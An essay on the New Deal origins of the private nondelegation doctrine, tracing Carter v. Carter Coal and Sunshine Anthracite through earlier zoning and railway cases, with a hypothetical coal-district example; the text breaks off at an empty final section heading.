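# Carter v. Carter Coal and the New Deal Origins of the Private Nondelegation Doctrine

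## Neighbors with power over property: the cases before the New Deal

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of the miners agree on wages and hours that bound the whole industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Under these decisions, some members of a trade may not write rules on their own that the law enforces against the rest, but they may help write them if a public body stays in charge. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine's basic outline to these two cases. The justices in 1936 had earlier cases to build on, mostly disputes between neighbors over a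 bay window, billboards and a home for old people.

### The basic concepts

The private nondelegation doctrine bars government from giving unsupervised governmental power to a private person or group. The older public nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to another branch of government. Courts apply the public doctrine loosely. Congress may give an agency discretion if it also supplies an intelligible principle, meaning guidance that the agency must follow. The phrase comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), where the Court let the President adjust tariffs to equalize production costs at home and abroad. According to Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, an annotation of the Constitution, the Court has found only two grants to public bodies unconstitutional for lack of such guidance, both in 1935. Whittington and Iuliano, in *The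 Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, collected more than two thousand federal and state challenges from before 1940 and found that courts often recited the doctrine but rarely acted on it.

Contingent legislation is law whose terms the legislature has fixed but which takes effect only when a stated event occurs. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Court upheld a statute that revived lapsed restraints on British shipping once the President proclaimed that France had stopped violating American neutral commerce. Congress had written the restraints, and the President only announced that the condition for reviving them had been met.

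Due process is the guarantee that no one loses life, liberty or property without fair legal process. The Fifth Amendment applies it to the federal government and the Fourteenth to the states. The zoning cases rest on the Fourteenth Amendment because they concerned city ordinances. The clause that vests federal legislative power in Congress does not limit what a city council may delegate to others, so these cases did not address whether Congress had given away too much of its own power. A landowner who sued a city had to show that it had treated the owner's property unfairly.

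### Building lines and billboards

The earliest of the zoning cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912). A Virginia statute of 1908 allowed cities to set building lines, which keep houses a certain distance back from the street. Richmond's council then passed an ordinance that required the city's committee on streets to establish a line whenever the owners of two-thirds of the property along a street requested one in writing. The line applied to their side of the block and had to be between five and thirty feet back. After that, the city would issue no permit for a building that crossed the line, and violators faced a fine of $25 to $500.

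Eubank owned a lot thirty-three feet wide on Grace Street. On December 19, 1908 he received a permit to build a detached brick house, using plans the building inspector had approved. Three weeks later two-thirds of the owners on his side of the block petitioned for a building line, and the committee set one about fourteen feet from the street, level with most of the existing houses. Eubank had his materials ready but had not started to build. Only the octagonal bay window in his plans crossed the new line, by about three feet. The city told him to set it back, the Board of Public Safety rejected his appeal, and the police court fined him $25.

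Virginia's highest court upheld the fine. According to a headnote to the state decision in vLex's *Eubank v. City of Richmond*, the court saw no improper grant of lawmaking power to the street committee because the committee could decide only where to put a line, not whether to set one. Justice Joseph McKenna, writing for the federal Supreme Court, saw the same fact as the main problem. He reasoned that if the committee had to act, the neighbors were making the decision and Eubank could do nothing about it.

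McKenna's other objection was that the ordinance gave the neighbors no standard to follow. A city may restrict the use of land under its police power, the general authority of government to protect public health, safety and welfare, and that public purpose justifies the restriction. If the ordinance had allowed petitions only where a line would keep fire from spreading, a judge could have compared a petition with that purpose. Richmond's ordinance required no purpose, so owners could demand a line for their own benefit or on a whim. Owners on one side of a street might, as a matter of taste, have the houses there set well back, while those opposite had theirs set well forward. One person who owned two-thirds of a block could impose a line on all the smaller owners. The limits of five and thirty feet did not supply a standard for the neighbors, because they restricted only the committee's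 choice of where the line would run.

McKenna admitted that he was testing the ordinance by its extreme possibilities. The actual petition looks mild, since most houses on the block already stood on the line. McKenna replied that even here one set of owners had controlled another's property, which he called "the vice of the ordinance." He left open whether a city could set building lines by itself. In *Gorieb v. Fox* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court held that it could, and upheld required setbacks from which the city council could grant hardship exceptions. The fault in Richmond's scheme therefore lay in who decided and on what basis, much more than in the use of building lines.

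Five years after *Eubank*, in *Thomas Cusack Co. v. City of Chicago* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court approved a rule that also depended on the neighbors. Chicago prohibited billboards on any block where half the buildings were purely residential, unless the owners of a majority of the frontage on both sides of the street consented in writing. Cusack, an outdoor advertising company, conceded that the city could reasonably regulate billboards but argued that the consent clause made the neighbors into legislators.

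The trial record contained evidence that rubbish around billboards caught fire, that filth piled up there, and that the boards gave cover to loiterers and criminals. Justice John Clarke thought that, given this evidence, Chicago could have banned billboards from residential blocks altogether. He reasoned that the consent clause therefore could not injure the company, since it gave the company a chance to win the neighbors over and escape what would otherwise be an absolute ban.

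Clarke then explained why *Eubank* did not control the case. In Richmond there was no restriction until the owners acted, and the street committee served as a "mere automatic register" of what they wanted. In Chicago the council itself had imposed the prohibition, and the neighbors could only remove it. Clarke regarded such consent as a familiar part of how laws operate and pointed to similar rules for saloons and garages. The arrangement somewhat resembles contingent legislation, with the neighbors' signatures as the event that lifts the ban. But a lawyer for Richmond could have described the petition for a building line in much the same way. McKenna dissented without giving reasons.

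The distinction between imposing a restriction and lifting one is troublesome because a drafter can write a rule in either form. Sanders (2021), in *Should Your Property Rights Be Subject to Your Neighbor's Veto?*, a commentary for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that litigates for property owners, gives the example of one town that allows short-term rentals unless the neighbors object and another that bans them unless the neighbors agree. By the logic of *Cusack*, only the second rule is valid, though the neighbors can stop a rental in both towns. If anything, the Chicago form is harder on the landowner. Eubank was free to build unless the owners of two-thirds of the property agreed to restrict his plans. Cusack needed the consent of a majority before it could put up a billboard, so its neighbors could stop it by doing nothing.

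### The home for the aged poor

The distinction was harder to maintain in the next case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Company v. Roberge* (1928). A trustee ran a charitable home for about fourteen poor old people in a former private residence on Lake Washington and wanted to replace the building with a fireproof house for thirty, at a cost of about $100,000. The new house would take up four percent of the roughly five-acre site, trees and shrubs would mostly hide it, and the nearest neighboring structure was 110 feet away.

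Seattle's 1923 zoning ordinance put the land in a district reserved for houses, schools, churches, parks and a few other uses. Some other uses, such as student boarding houses and community clubhouses, needed approval from the Board of Public Works after a public hearing. A 1925 amendment instead allowed charitable homes for children or old people if the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet consented in writing. The trustee applied without any consents, and the superintendent of building, Roberge, refused the permit for that reason alone. The Washington courts sided with him.

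Justice Pierce Butler, for the Court, held the consent requirement void and ordered the city to issue the permit. Under the two-thirds rule, the owners of little more than a third of the nearby land could block the home simply by doing nothing. As in *Eubank*, the superintendent had to abide by the outcome, nobody could review it, and the ordinance gave the owners no standard to apply. Butler added that the neighbors "are not bound by any official duty" and may refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons. A neighbor who refused out of spite would not be abusing an office, as an official would, but Seattle had given that private preference the force of law.

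Shortly after the decision, Havighurst (1930), a law professor at West Virginia University, offered a good reply to this in *Property Owners' Consent Provisions in Zoning Ordinances*. He thought it a mistake to judge neighbors as if they were a public board. Such ordinances exist to protect the people next door, who are supposed to consider their own interests and who collectively waive a protection when they consent. If they refuse, the landowner can still challenge the underlying restriction in court as unreasonable. Havighurst worried more that some owners might sell their consent, leaving the neighbors who had refused with the nuisance and no compensation. He considered the arrangement undoubtedly constitutional if consents were only advisory and a public body made the final decision.

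*Roberge* does not fit the distinction in *Cusack*, judging by the ordinance's form. Seattle's ordinance allowed only listed uses in the district, and a charitable home was on the list only if the neighbors consented. Like Chicago's ordinance, it was a general prohibition that neighbors could lift. Clarke's argument about injury also applies, because without the consent clause the trustee would seem to have had no right to build the home there. Havighurst concluded that the Court had "tacitly repudiated" the distinction.

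The Court's own answer relied on the nature of the two uses. Evidence had shown that billboards were liable to endanger a residential district, while nothing in the record suggested that the home would injure or even annoy anyone. Butler also inferred that the council found such homes in harmony with the public interest and the zoning plan, because the ordinance provided for them in the district, even if subject to consent. This let him treat the amendment as a permission that the neighbors could nullify, which makes the case more like *Eubank*, where private owners imposed a restriction of their own.

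This second step is weaker than the first. Chicago also allowed billboards where the neighbors agreed, and nobody inferred that its council thought billboards harmless. Butler declined to decide whether Seattle could exclude the home by a general zoning law. If it could, the trustee's position would look much like Cusack's. Havighurst also doubted the contrast between the uses, because a billboard is harmful in some places and not in others. He suspected that the Court had simply changed its mind about consent rules.

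The decisions can still be reconciled on a narrower ground. Neighbors may lift a restriction that the city could justify without them, and in Chicago the evidence about fire and crime justified the restriction. In Seattle no one had shown a public reason to keep the home out, so the restriction rested only on the neighbors' refusal. Sanders reads *Roberge* similarly, as confining the neighbors' veto to nuisances. Later courts have not always read it that way. When a District of Columbia law required tenants' consent before a landlord could turn apartments into condominiums, a federal appeals panel held in *Silverman v. Barry* (1984) that *Eubank* and *Roberge* ruled out this sort of delegation. Four years later another panel in the same litigation upheld the law under *Cusack*, as a general prohibition that private citizens could waive.

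Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, groups *Eubank* and *Roberge* with other due process cases about self-interested decision-makers, such as *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), in which a mayor who sat as a judge had a financial stake in convictions. On this view, it makes no difference that the neighbors were private persons, because a biased public official would violate due process just as much. Their interest also didn't have to be financial. They may have cared about property values, the look of the street, or not living next to a retirement home. Due process also binds the federal government, through the Fifth Amendment, so the Court in *Carter Coal* could cite *Eubank* and *Roberge* against an act of Congress.

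### A private standard that became federal law

Congress had already given a private group a part in making federal law, and the Court had accepted it with little discussion. Section 5 of the Safety Appliance Act of 1893 authorized the American Railway Association, a private body, to choose a standard height for drawbars, the bars that couple freight cars, and the greatest permissible variation between empty and loaded cars. Brakemen had to step between cars to join them, and bars at different heights made that more dangerous. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, had to give notice of the association's choice "at once." If the association failed to choose, the commission would set the standard. From July 1895, no car that failed to meet the standard could run in interstate traffic. For ordinary track, the association chose a height of 34½ inches above the rails,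 with a variation of up to three inches.

George W. Taylor, a brakeman, died between two cars he was trying to couple, and the administratrix of his estate sued the railroad, claiming that the cars' drawbars violated the federal rule. The railroad argued, among other things, that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated legislative power to the association and the commission. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway Co. v. Taylor* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in a single paragraph. Justice William Moody wrote that *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), which allowed the Secretary of the Treasury to set minimum standards for imported tea, had settled the issue. The railroad still won a reversal, because the trial judge had told the jury that a fully loaded car's drawbar must sit at exactly 31½ inches, when the rule set that height only as a minimum.

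Volokh counts *Taylor* among at least four decisions that upheld grants of federal power to private parties, along with *Butte City Water Co. v. Baker* (1905), which concerned rules that miners made for their local districts on public land. Moody's comparison supports that reading because he treated a trade association and a cabinet officer as equivalent and did not mention that the association was private. The commission could no more refuse the association's figure than Richmond's street committee could refuse a petition. If a public body's lack of discretion were enough to invalidate a scheme, the Court should have struck down section 5 too.

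But one paragraph is weak support for a general rule. The railroad's objection also concerned the powers of Congress, whereas Eubank's concerned fairness to a property owner. Congress had itself decided the main question, that drawbars must match, and left the association to pick a number. Whether a private standard offends due process depends, as Volokh argues of outside rule-makers generally, on whether those who set it gain from choosing one standard over another. A railway whose cars already stood at 34½ inches may have saved some money on alterations, but Moody's opinion does not discuss this.

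## The case against private lawmaking: Carter v. Carter Coal, 1936

Railways probably cared little which drawbar height their association picked, but in the coal industry a rule about wages could decide which mines stayed open. Producers of bituminous coal, the soft coal that fueled factories and power stations, could dig much more than they could sell. Time's *Coal Regulation Illegal*, written a few years after *Carter Coal*, reported 13,500 producers, none with even 5 percent of the business. Wages made up about two-thirds of the cost of a ton, so an owner who wanted to undercut a rival often lowered wages, and the rival then did the same.

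Justice Benjamin Cardozo described the coal industry's troubles in his opinion in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Prices had fallen so low that few owners could make a profit, and wages had fallen with them. Strikes, some nationwide, led to bloodshed. Congress and special commissions held nineteen investigations or hearings on the coal mines between 1913 and 1935.

### The end of the industry codes

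Congress first tried to stop such price wars across the whole economy. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 allowed trade associations to draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries, with rules on wages, hours and business practices. Once the President approved a code, it bound every firm in the trade. The coal industry had a code until the Supreme Court ended the system in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). That case involved Brooklyn poultry dealers convicted of breaking the live poultry code.

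In Schechter Poultry (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the Court that Congress could not let trade associations enact laws for their own industries, calling such a delegation "utterly inconsistent with the constitutional prerogatives and duties of Congress." The President's approval did not make the industry codes valid, because the act let him approve almost any rule he thought would be good for a trade.

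The remark about trade associations did not decide the case by itself, because no code took effect without the President's signature. It mattered more three months later, when Congress passed a coal law under which the industry's agreements on wages and hours needed no official's signature.

### The labor clause

The Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935 created a National Bituminous Coal Commission and divided the coalfields into 23 districts, each with a board to set minimum prices. The act also required the commission to draw up a coal code with many required rules. Producers who accepted the code became members. Part III(g) of the code dealt with hours and wages.

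Producers of more than two-thirds of the previous year's national tonnage could agree on maximum daily and weekly hours with the representatives of more than half of the country's miners. Every code member then had to keep to those hours. Within a district or group of districts, producers of more than two-thirds of the tonnage and representatives of a majority of the miners could likewise set minimum wages for every code member in the area. The parties had to file a wage agreement with a federal labor board, but the clause gave the board no power to change or reject it. The clause also gave no guidance on what hours or wages would be reasonable.

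Because the clause counted owners by tonnage, a few large firms could outweigh many small ones. In a hypothetical district with five large mines and twenty small ones, the large mines have better machinery, so each of their miners produces twice as much coal as a miner at a small mine. The large mines and their miners' union agree to raise the minimum wage by 50 cents a day, and every miner works 200 days a year.

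| | Five large mines | Twenty small mines |
|---|---|---|
| Tons a year | 2,500,000 (71%) | 1,000,000 (29%) |
| Miners | 2,500 (56%) | 2,000 (44%) |
| Tons per miner | 1,000 | 500 |
| Cost of the raise per ton | 10 cents | 20 cents |

The five large mines and their workers meet both thresholds, so their agreement binds every code member in the district. Twenty of the twenty-five owners and 2,000 of the 4,500 miners have no say in it. The raise also costs the small mines twice as much per ton as it costs the large ones.

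The act's price rules would make up only part of that difference. Minimum prices had to reflect average costs across a price area, including changes in wages. If this district were its own price area, the raise would increase both the average cost and the minimum price by about 13 cents a ton. At that price, the large mines' margins would rise by about 3 cents a ton, and the small mines' would fall by about 7 cents. The small mines' workers would earn more only if the mines could stay in business.

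An owner could avoid the agreement by refusing to join the code, but the act made this expensive. It imposed a tax of 15 percent on the value of all coal at the mine and gave code members a credit, called a drawback, for nine-tenths of the tax. A small mine that sold $100,000 worth of coal would owe $15,000 outside the code and $1,500 inside it. If that mine were in the invented district and had 100 miners, the raise would cost it $10,000 a year, and it would still save $3,500 by joining. The owner would save money by accepting any agreement that cost less than $13,500 a year, however unfair the terms. Federal agencies also could not buy coal from a mine outside the code, and federal contractors could not use that coal on government work.

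### Sutherland's argument

On August 31, 1935, the day after the act took effect, James Walter Carter, president and a stockholder of the Carter Coal Company, sued the company to stop it from joining the code. The company's directors agreed with him that the act was unconstitutional, but they had decided to join anyway because they feared the tax might bankrupt the firm.

The trial courts disagreed about the act. In Carter's case, a court in the District of Columbia rejected the labor provisions and upheld the price rules. In *R.C. Tway Coal Co. v. Glenn* (1935), brought by several Kentucky coal companies, a federal district court upheld the entire act, although it read part III(g) as making the agreed hours binding on all code members. The Supreme Court took both cases before the appeals courts had ruled and decided them together on May 18, 1936.

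Justice George Sutherland wrote the Court's opinion for five justices. He began his argument on delegation with compulsion, because if membership in the code had been voluntary, the small producers could be said to have agreed to whatever the majority chose. Sutherland thought the tax made any such agreement fictional. He reasoned that a person who acts to avoid a financial penalty consents no more than one who acts to avoid jail. The government did not defend the charge as an ordinary tax, and it conceded that the charge could stand only if Congress had power to impose the rules that the charge enforced.

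Sutherland concluded that the clause let a majority regulate the affairs of an unwilling minority, which might consist of owners, miners or both. He considered this worse than delegation to officials, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form." An official or public body is "presumptively disinterested," he wrote, but Congress had given the power to private persons whose interests were often opposed to those of others in the same business.

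Sutherland supported this with evidence about the industry. In some places coal dealers competed only with each other, while in others they also competed with electricity and natural gas. A wage that one owner could easily pay might therefore ruin another. Sutherland attributed the producers' disagreement over the code to their conflicting interests. The briefs in the case support him, since code members filed one in favor of the act and other groups of producers filed briefs against it.

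Sutherland concluded that producing coal is a private activity and regulating its production is a governmental one, so one person may not be given the power to regulate the business of another, "and especially of a competitor." He thought the clause violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process so clearly that he needed only to cite *Schechter*, *Eubank* and *Roberge*, the same three cases the lawyers for the Kentucky companies had relied on.

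The citations don't all concern the same rule. *A Modest Revision of Accepted Wisdom* (2017), a post on the law blog Balkinization, observes that Sutherland named due process as the violation but used the language of delegation and cited the part of *Schechter* about Congress's own powers. The zoning cases fit his reasoning better. Part III(g) resembled Richmond's ordinance because Congress had set no hours or wages and left a private majority to impose them. *Cusack* would have helped the government little, because the billboard rule in that case only let neighbors lift a ban that the city had imposed.

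Sutherland's general statement goes further than the case required. The Court had already allowed the American Railway Association to regulate the business of other railways by choosing a drawbar height, a decision Sutherland did not mention. His reasoning is more persuasive if it depends on all the facts he had described together: a private majority set terms for its competitors, those terms affected who would make money, and the government punished anyone who refused them.

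He might also have considered that part III(g) required employers and miners to agree. Owners usually want low wages and unions want high ones, so each side had some reason to resist the other's extreme demands. But a bargain between opponents can still be unfair to people outside it. In the invented district, the large mines can afford to give their workers a raise partly because the same raise hurts the small mines more.

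### The Commerce Clause ground

The Court also held that the labor provisions exceeded Congress's power under the Commerce Clause to regulate trade among the states, and Sutherland discussed this reason at much greater length. He held that mining coal is production, which happens before trade begins, and that hiring miners and setting their pay are therefore local matters. In his view, labor disputes affected interstate trade only indirectly, however large the effect. He reasoned that if one man producing a single ton affected trade indirectly, many men producing many tons would still affect it only indirectly.

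The commerce ruling would have prevented Congress from setting miners' wages by any method, including writing a figure into the statute or leaving the matter to a federal commission. The delegation ruling concerned the method Congress chose. Even if Congress could regulate wages in the mines, it could not give the job to some of the mine owners and miners. Either ruling was enough to invalidate part III(g), and the delegation ruling did not depend on the narrow view of interstate commerce that the Court soon abandoned.

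The majority never decided whether the act's price rules were valid. Sutherland thought Congress would not have passed them without the labor provisions, because fair prices depended on the cost of labor. He therefore struck down both the price rules and the labor provisions, although the act provided that the rest should survive if one part was invalid. Counsel for the United Mine Workers, who had helped draft the bill, had told a House subcommittee that the union wanted the price rules even if the labor provisions fell.

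### Hughes and the argument that an agreement is an event

Hughes agreed that part III(g) was invalid but would have upheld the price rules. His separate opinion distinguishes between the provision's defects more carefully than Sutherland's does. Hughes objected that Congress had delegated a broad power to fix hours and wages "without standards or limitation." He also objected that some producers and employees could make rules for others who had never agreed to them, guided only by their own views of what was useful. He concluded that this second defect violated due process apart from any question of delegation. He also agreed with the majority that part III(g) exceeded Congress's power under the Commerce Clause.

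Congress could have added the missing standards, for example by requiring wages to reflect the cost of living or hours to reflect the danger of the work. But the large producers would still have been making rules for their competitors, so the due process problem would have remained. Sutherland's paragraph on delegation did not discuss standards, though Carter's lawyer, Frederick Wood, had stressed them in his oral argument. Wood told the Court that the government had admitted a similar power would be unconstitutional in the hands of a public official, and he saw no reason to allow private persons more freedom.

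The government argued that Congress had not delegated anything and defended the clause as contingent legislation. In its view, Congress had decided that code members must follow the hours and wages on which most of the industry agreed. The agreement only brought this duty into force, much as the President's proclamation had revived the restraints on British shipping in *The Brig Aurora*.

The government had good precedent for a broad view of what counts as an event. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Court upheld a tariff law that told the President to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and some other goods from countries whose own duties on American products he considered unreasonable. The event therefore depended partly on the President's judgment. *Clark Distilling Co. v. Western Maryland Railway Co.* (1917) was probably even more useful to the government. Congress had prohibited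 shipments of liquor into a state in violation of that state's laws, so what the federal law prohibited depended on what state legislatures decided. The Court found no improper delegation. The government could argue that if a federal duty could vary with rules Congress had not written, the missing figures in part III(g) did not make it unconstitutional.

The government could also present the clause as an extension of ordinary practice in the mines. Since 1898, producers across Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and western Pennsylvania had negotiated area-wide wage agreements with the union. Part III(g) required large majorities to support such an agreement, then applied its terms to the remaining firms so that they could not undercut it.

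Hughes replied that this argument would leave no limits on delegation. Congress could name any official or private person and declare that person's orders to be "events." The orders would then have the force of law, with penalties for disobedience, and Congress could still claim to have made the law itself. On this reasoning, the trade associations in *Schechter* could have written binding codes without the President's approval.

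The reply works well because part III(g) contained no terms of its own. A merchant could learn from the statute in *The Brig Aurora* what would be illegal if the President issued his proclamation, whereas a mine owner could learn from part III(g) only who would choose the rules. The reply works less well against the liquor case, which Hughes did not discuss, because a distiller also had to look beyond the federal statute for the actual prohibition. State legislatures, unlike private groups, make law for the public and answer to voters, but that difference supports Hughes's due process objection more than his objection about standards.

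### How the justices voted

Six justices, the five in the majority and Hughes, found part III(g) invalid. Cardozo, joined by Justices Louis Brandeis and Harlan Stone, thought it was too early to decide whether it was valid. *Carter v. Carter Coal* (2013), a casebook note from Oxford University Press, likewise records that the dissenters did not address the minimum-wage provisions.

Carter had brought what is now called a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in all its applications. Cardozo replied that nobody had yet applied this part of the law to anyone, and wrote that Carter and the other companies were "crying before they are really hurt." Owners and miners might take years to reach an agreement under part III(g), or never reach one. The act also let producers join the code and still contest its rules in court later.

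Cardozo warned that "silence must not be taken as importing acquiescence," so it would be wrong to count the three dissenters as supporters of the clause. In his *Schechter* concurrence a year earlier, he had called the industry codes "delegation running riot." But the decision wasn't unanimous on private delegation either, since the dissenters could have condemned the clause and chose not to.

The dissenters would have upheld the price rules. Cardozo rejected the claim that these rules delegated too much power, because the boards and the commission had to follow standards. Prices had to be just and equitable, take account of average production costs, and reflect the market value of different kinds and sizes of coal. He saw no reason to assume that a commission advised by people with experience in the industry could not apply these standards. The government's lawyer, John Dickinson, had also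 told the Court that the district boards' prices would bind nobody until the commission approved them, which he could not have said about the wage agreements.

### Jaffe's criticism

In his Harvard Law Review article *Law Making by Private Groups* (1937), Louis Jaffe, a legal scholar and former law clerk to Brandeis, questioned the majority's picture of lawmaking. He argued that private groups already make much of the law that people live under, because courts enforce the contracts these groups write and legislatures often pass the rules that organized interests want. A statute that openly gives such groups a part in lawmaking reveals an influence that the usual account of legislation hides.

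Before 1935, a coal owner who cut wages put pressure on every rival to do the same, and the rivals' miners had no vote on the matter. After the Court struck down part III(g), small producers and miners were still subject to the power of others in the industry through competition, whose effects many of them had found disastrous.

There is a good reply to this on the Court's behalf. A contract normally binds only those who sign it, whereas part III(g) was aimed at those who had refused to. An interest group that wants a law must persuade legislators to vote for it, and the public can remove those legislators. The large producers in the hypothetical district would need to persuade only their own miners' union. A rival's wage cut can make it unprofitable for an owner to pay more, but an owner who does so breaks no law and owes no penalty.

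Majority rule in labor relations is a closer parallel. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a union chosen by most of the workers in a bargaining unit negotiates for all of them, including those who voted against it. If the Constitution barred giving anyone legal power over an unwilling minority, it would bar this arrangement too. But the act did not force an employer to accept a contract negotiated by its competitors, as part III(g) did.

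## The case for private participation under government control, 1939 to 1940

Hughes had objected to part III(g) partly because it let some producers make rules for others who had never agreed to them. Less than three years later, he wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), a case about tobacco auctions. The opinion allowed two-thirds of the farmers voting in a referendum to bring a federal rule into force against everyone else at their market.

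### The tobacco growers' vote

Growers brought their tobacco to warehouses, where an auctioneer sold about one basket every ten seconds. The buyers were experts at grading tobacco and most growers were not, so growers had trouble telling whether a bid was fair. The Tobacco Inspection Act of 1935 authorized the Secretary of Agriculture to set official grades and to designate markets where federal inspectors would grade the tobacco before each sale. Once he designated a market, anyone who offered ungraded tobacco at auction there risked a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both.

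The Secretary could designate a market only if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum approved. At Oxford, North Carolina, more than 8,600 growers received ballots and 1,896 returned them, with 1,782 in favor of inspection. That was 94 percent of the votes cast but about a fifth of the growers who could have voted. The Secretary had too few trained inspectors for all forty of the state's auction markets, so he designated only Oxford and two others.

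Oxford's warehousemen and auctioneers sued. They had no vote on grading, and they feared losing business to warehouses in towns without inspection. Their lawyers quoted *Carter Coal* and pointed out that the growers who had voted for grading at Oxford could still sell ungraded tobacco elsewhere.

Hughes answered that Congress had written the rule itself and had only made the growers' approval a condition of applying it. He contrasted this with *Carter Coal*, where producers could "make the law and force it upon a minority." He also quoted *J. W. Hampton*, the tariff case in which the Court had compared the President's role to that of local voters who decide whether a state law takes effect in their district.

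Hughes cited *Cusack* as an example of a similar condition, but the comparison is loose because the neighbors in Chicago could only lift a ban, whereas no restriction applied at Oxford until the growers voted for one. The tobacco act looks more like the ordinance in *Eubank*, under which two-thirds of the owners could bring a restriction into force. Hughes distinguished *Roberge* but did not mention *Eubank*. Even if the vote was a condition, it also settled whether the law would bind the growers who opposed it and the warehousemen who could not vote.

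His distinction is stronger as a point about who chose the terms. The growers could accept or refuse inspection, but they could not write the grades or exempt their own tobacco. The coal majority could pick a wage that hurt its rivals more than itself, while growers at Oxford got the same inspection however they voted. The act also specified what a favorable vote would bring, which part III(g) did not. If the growers refused inspection, everyone remained as free as before, whereas a refusal by the neighbors in Seattle stopped a landowner from building.

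This helps the outvoted growers more than the warehousemen, who had to obey a rule their customers had voted for. Hughes dealt with their due process claim mostly on the facts. The act did not change the fees they charged or take their property, and the evidence suggested they would gain more business from growers who wanted inspection than they lost from those who did not. A business that could prove serious losses from such a vote would have a better claim. Justices James McReynolds and Pierce Butler, the author of *Roberge*, dissented without giving reasons.

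### The milk order

A few months later, in *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939), the Supreme Court considered a vote with more money at stake. The Secretary of Agriculture had issued an order setting minimum prices that milk dealers had to pay farmers for milk sold in and around New York City. When dealers refused to sign a marketing agreement on similar terms, the Secretary could still issue the order if the President approved and two-thirds of the producers, by number or by volume, favored it. A cooperative could cast the votes of all its members.

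The Court reasoned that because Congress could have put the order into effect without asking anyone, it could also require the producers' approval. But the power to make a rule does not always include the power to let private persons decide when it applies. The Court had held in *Gorieb* that a city may set building lines itself, yet in *Eubank* it had barred Richmond from letting the neighbors impose them.

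The dairy farmers were also voting on what other people would pay them, so they had a more direct interest than the tobacco growers. But the order is easier to defend because the Secretary wrote its terms. Public hearings had produced nearly three thousand pages of testimony, the statute listed the kinds of terms he could include, and dealers could challenge the order before him and then in court. McReynolds and Butler dissented again, but they objected to the Secretary's broad power over prices, not to the farmers' vote.

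### The coal act of 1937

The tobacco and milk votes let private groups accept or refuse rules that officials had written, while in the coal industry Congress let producers draft some of the rules. *The Bituminous Coal Act of 1937*, a chapter of Fisher and James's (1955) study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes how the drafters of the new law responded to *Carter Coal*. They dropped the clause that extended wage and hour agreements to the whole industry and added a declaration that miners had the right to organize and bargain. They kept minimum prices, which were supposed to earn owners enough to pay the wages they negotiated.

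Each coal district again had a board. Code members elected half of the producers' representatives with one vote per member and the other half with votes weighted by tonnage, so that both small and large firms had some influence. The main miners' union in the district chose one more board member. The boards could propose minimum prices, but only the National Bituminous Coal Commission could put them into effect, and it could approve, reject or change any proposal.

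According to Fisher and James, the boards under the 1935 act set prices that took effect unless the commission disapproved them, and critics complained that this gave producers too much control. The government's lawyer described the 1935 act differently to the Court, but the 1937 act removed any doubt by limiting the boards to proposing prices.

The commission had seven members, including two former coal producers and two former miners, but none could keep a financial interest in coal or competing fuels. The act required prices to roughly cover the average cost of production across a large area, reflect the market value of different coals, treat producers fairly and take account of consumers. A separate official, the Consumers' Counsel, could question witnesses and call for investigations on behalf of coal buyers.

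A producer could still refuse to join the code, but refusing cost more than before. Nonmembers now owed a tax of 19.5 percent of the sale price, from which members were exempt, compared with a net 13.5 percent under the 1935 act. Time called the tax "admittedly ruinous."

The city of Atlanta, which bought coal from other states, brought an early challenge because it objected to paying fixed prices. In *City of Atlanta v. National Bituminous Coal Com'n* (1939), three judges in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the act. They thought its standards were definite enough and stressed that the commission could set prices only after notice and a hearing. They did not discuss the district boards. The Supreme Court later dismissed the case because the city lacked standing.

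### Sunshine Anthracite and the subordination test

The Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company mined coal in Arkansas and had never joined the code. It first argued before the commission that its coal was not bituminous, and lost. When the government demanded the 19.5 percent tax, the company sued to stop the collection, claiming among other things that Congress had delegated its legislative power. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act with only McReynolds dissenting.

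Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, readily agreed that the tax was mainly a way of enforcing the code. He held that Congress may use a tax to enforce rules it has the power to make, and that it may regulate the price of coal sold across state lines. He found the standards for prices at least as definite as the "just and reasonable" rates that other agencies already set.

Douglas rejected the claim that Congress had handed its power to the industry. He wrote that code members "function subordinately to the Commission," which "determines the prices" and has "authority and surveillance" over the activities of the code authorities. He concluded that the industry had no lawmaking power and that the scheme was "unquestionably valid." Later courts took from this passage the subordination test, which allows private parties to help regulate if they act under an agency that has authority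 and surveillance over them.

Under the 1937 act, the five large mines in the hypothetical coal district and their union could still agree on a 50-cent raise, but their agreement would not bind the twenty small mines. If the large mines persuaded the district board to propose prices that favored them, the commission could change those prices before they became binding.

Douglas cited only *Currin* "and cases cited" there for support, although the tobacco growers in that case had voted on a rule rather than drafted one. He did not explain why the plan met Sutherland's objection that competitors are not disinterested. The likely answer is that a biased proposal does no legal harm until a public body adopts it. Havighurst had taken much the same view of advisory consents in zoning.

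That answer assumes that the public body decides for itself. The passage leaves open how closely the commission must examine a proposal, and whether the power to reject one would be enough if the commission never used it. Douglas had little evidence of how the commission worked in practice, because when he wrote in May 1940 it had withdrawn its first prices and their replacements were not yet in force. He relied instead on the powers the statute gave the commission.

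A scheme needs both an agency that controls the private group and a statute that guides the agency. Supervision alone was not enough in *Schechter*, where the President's approval did not save the industry codes. The coal commission, unlike the President, had to follow definite standards.

### How the commission used its power

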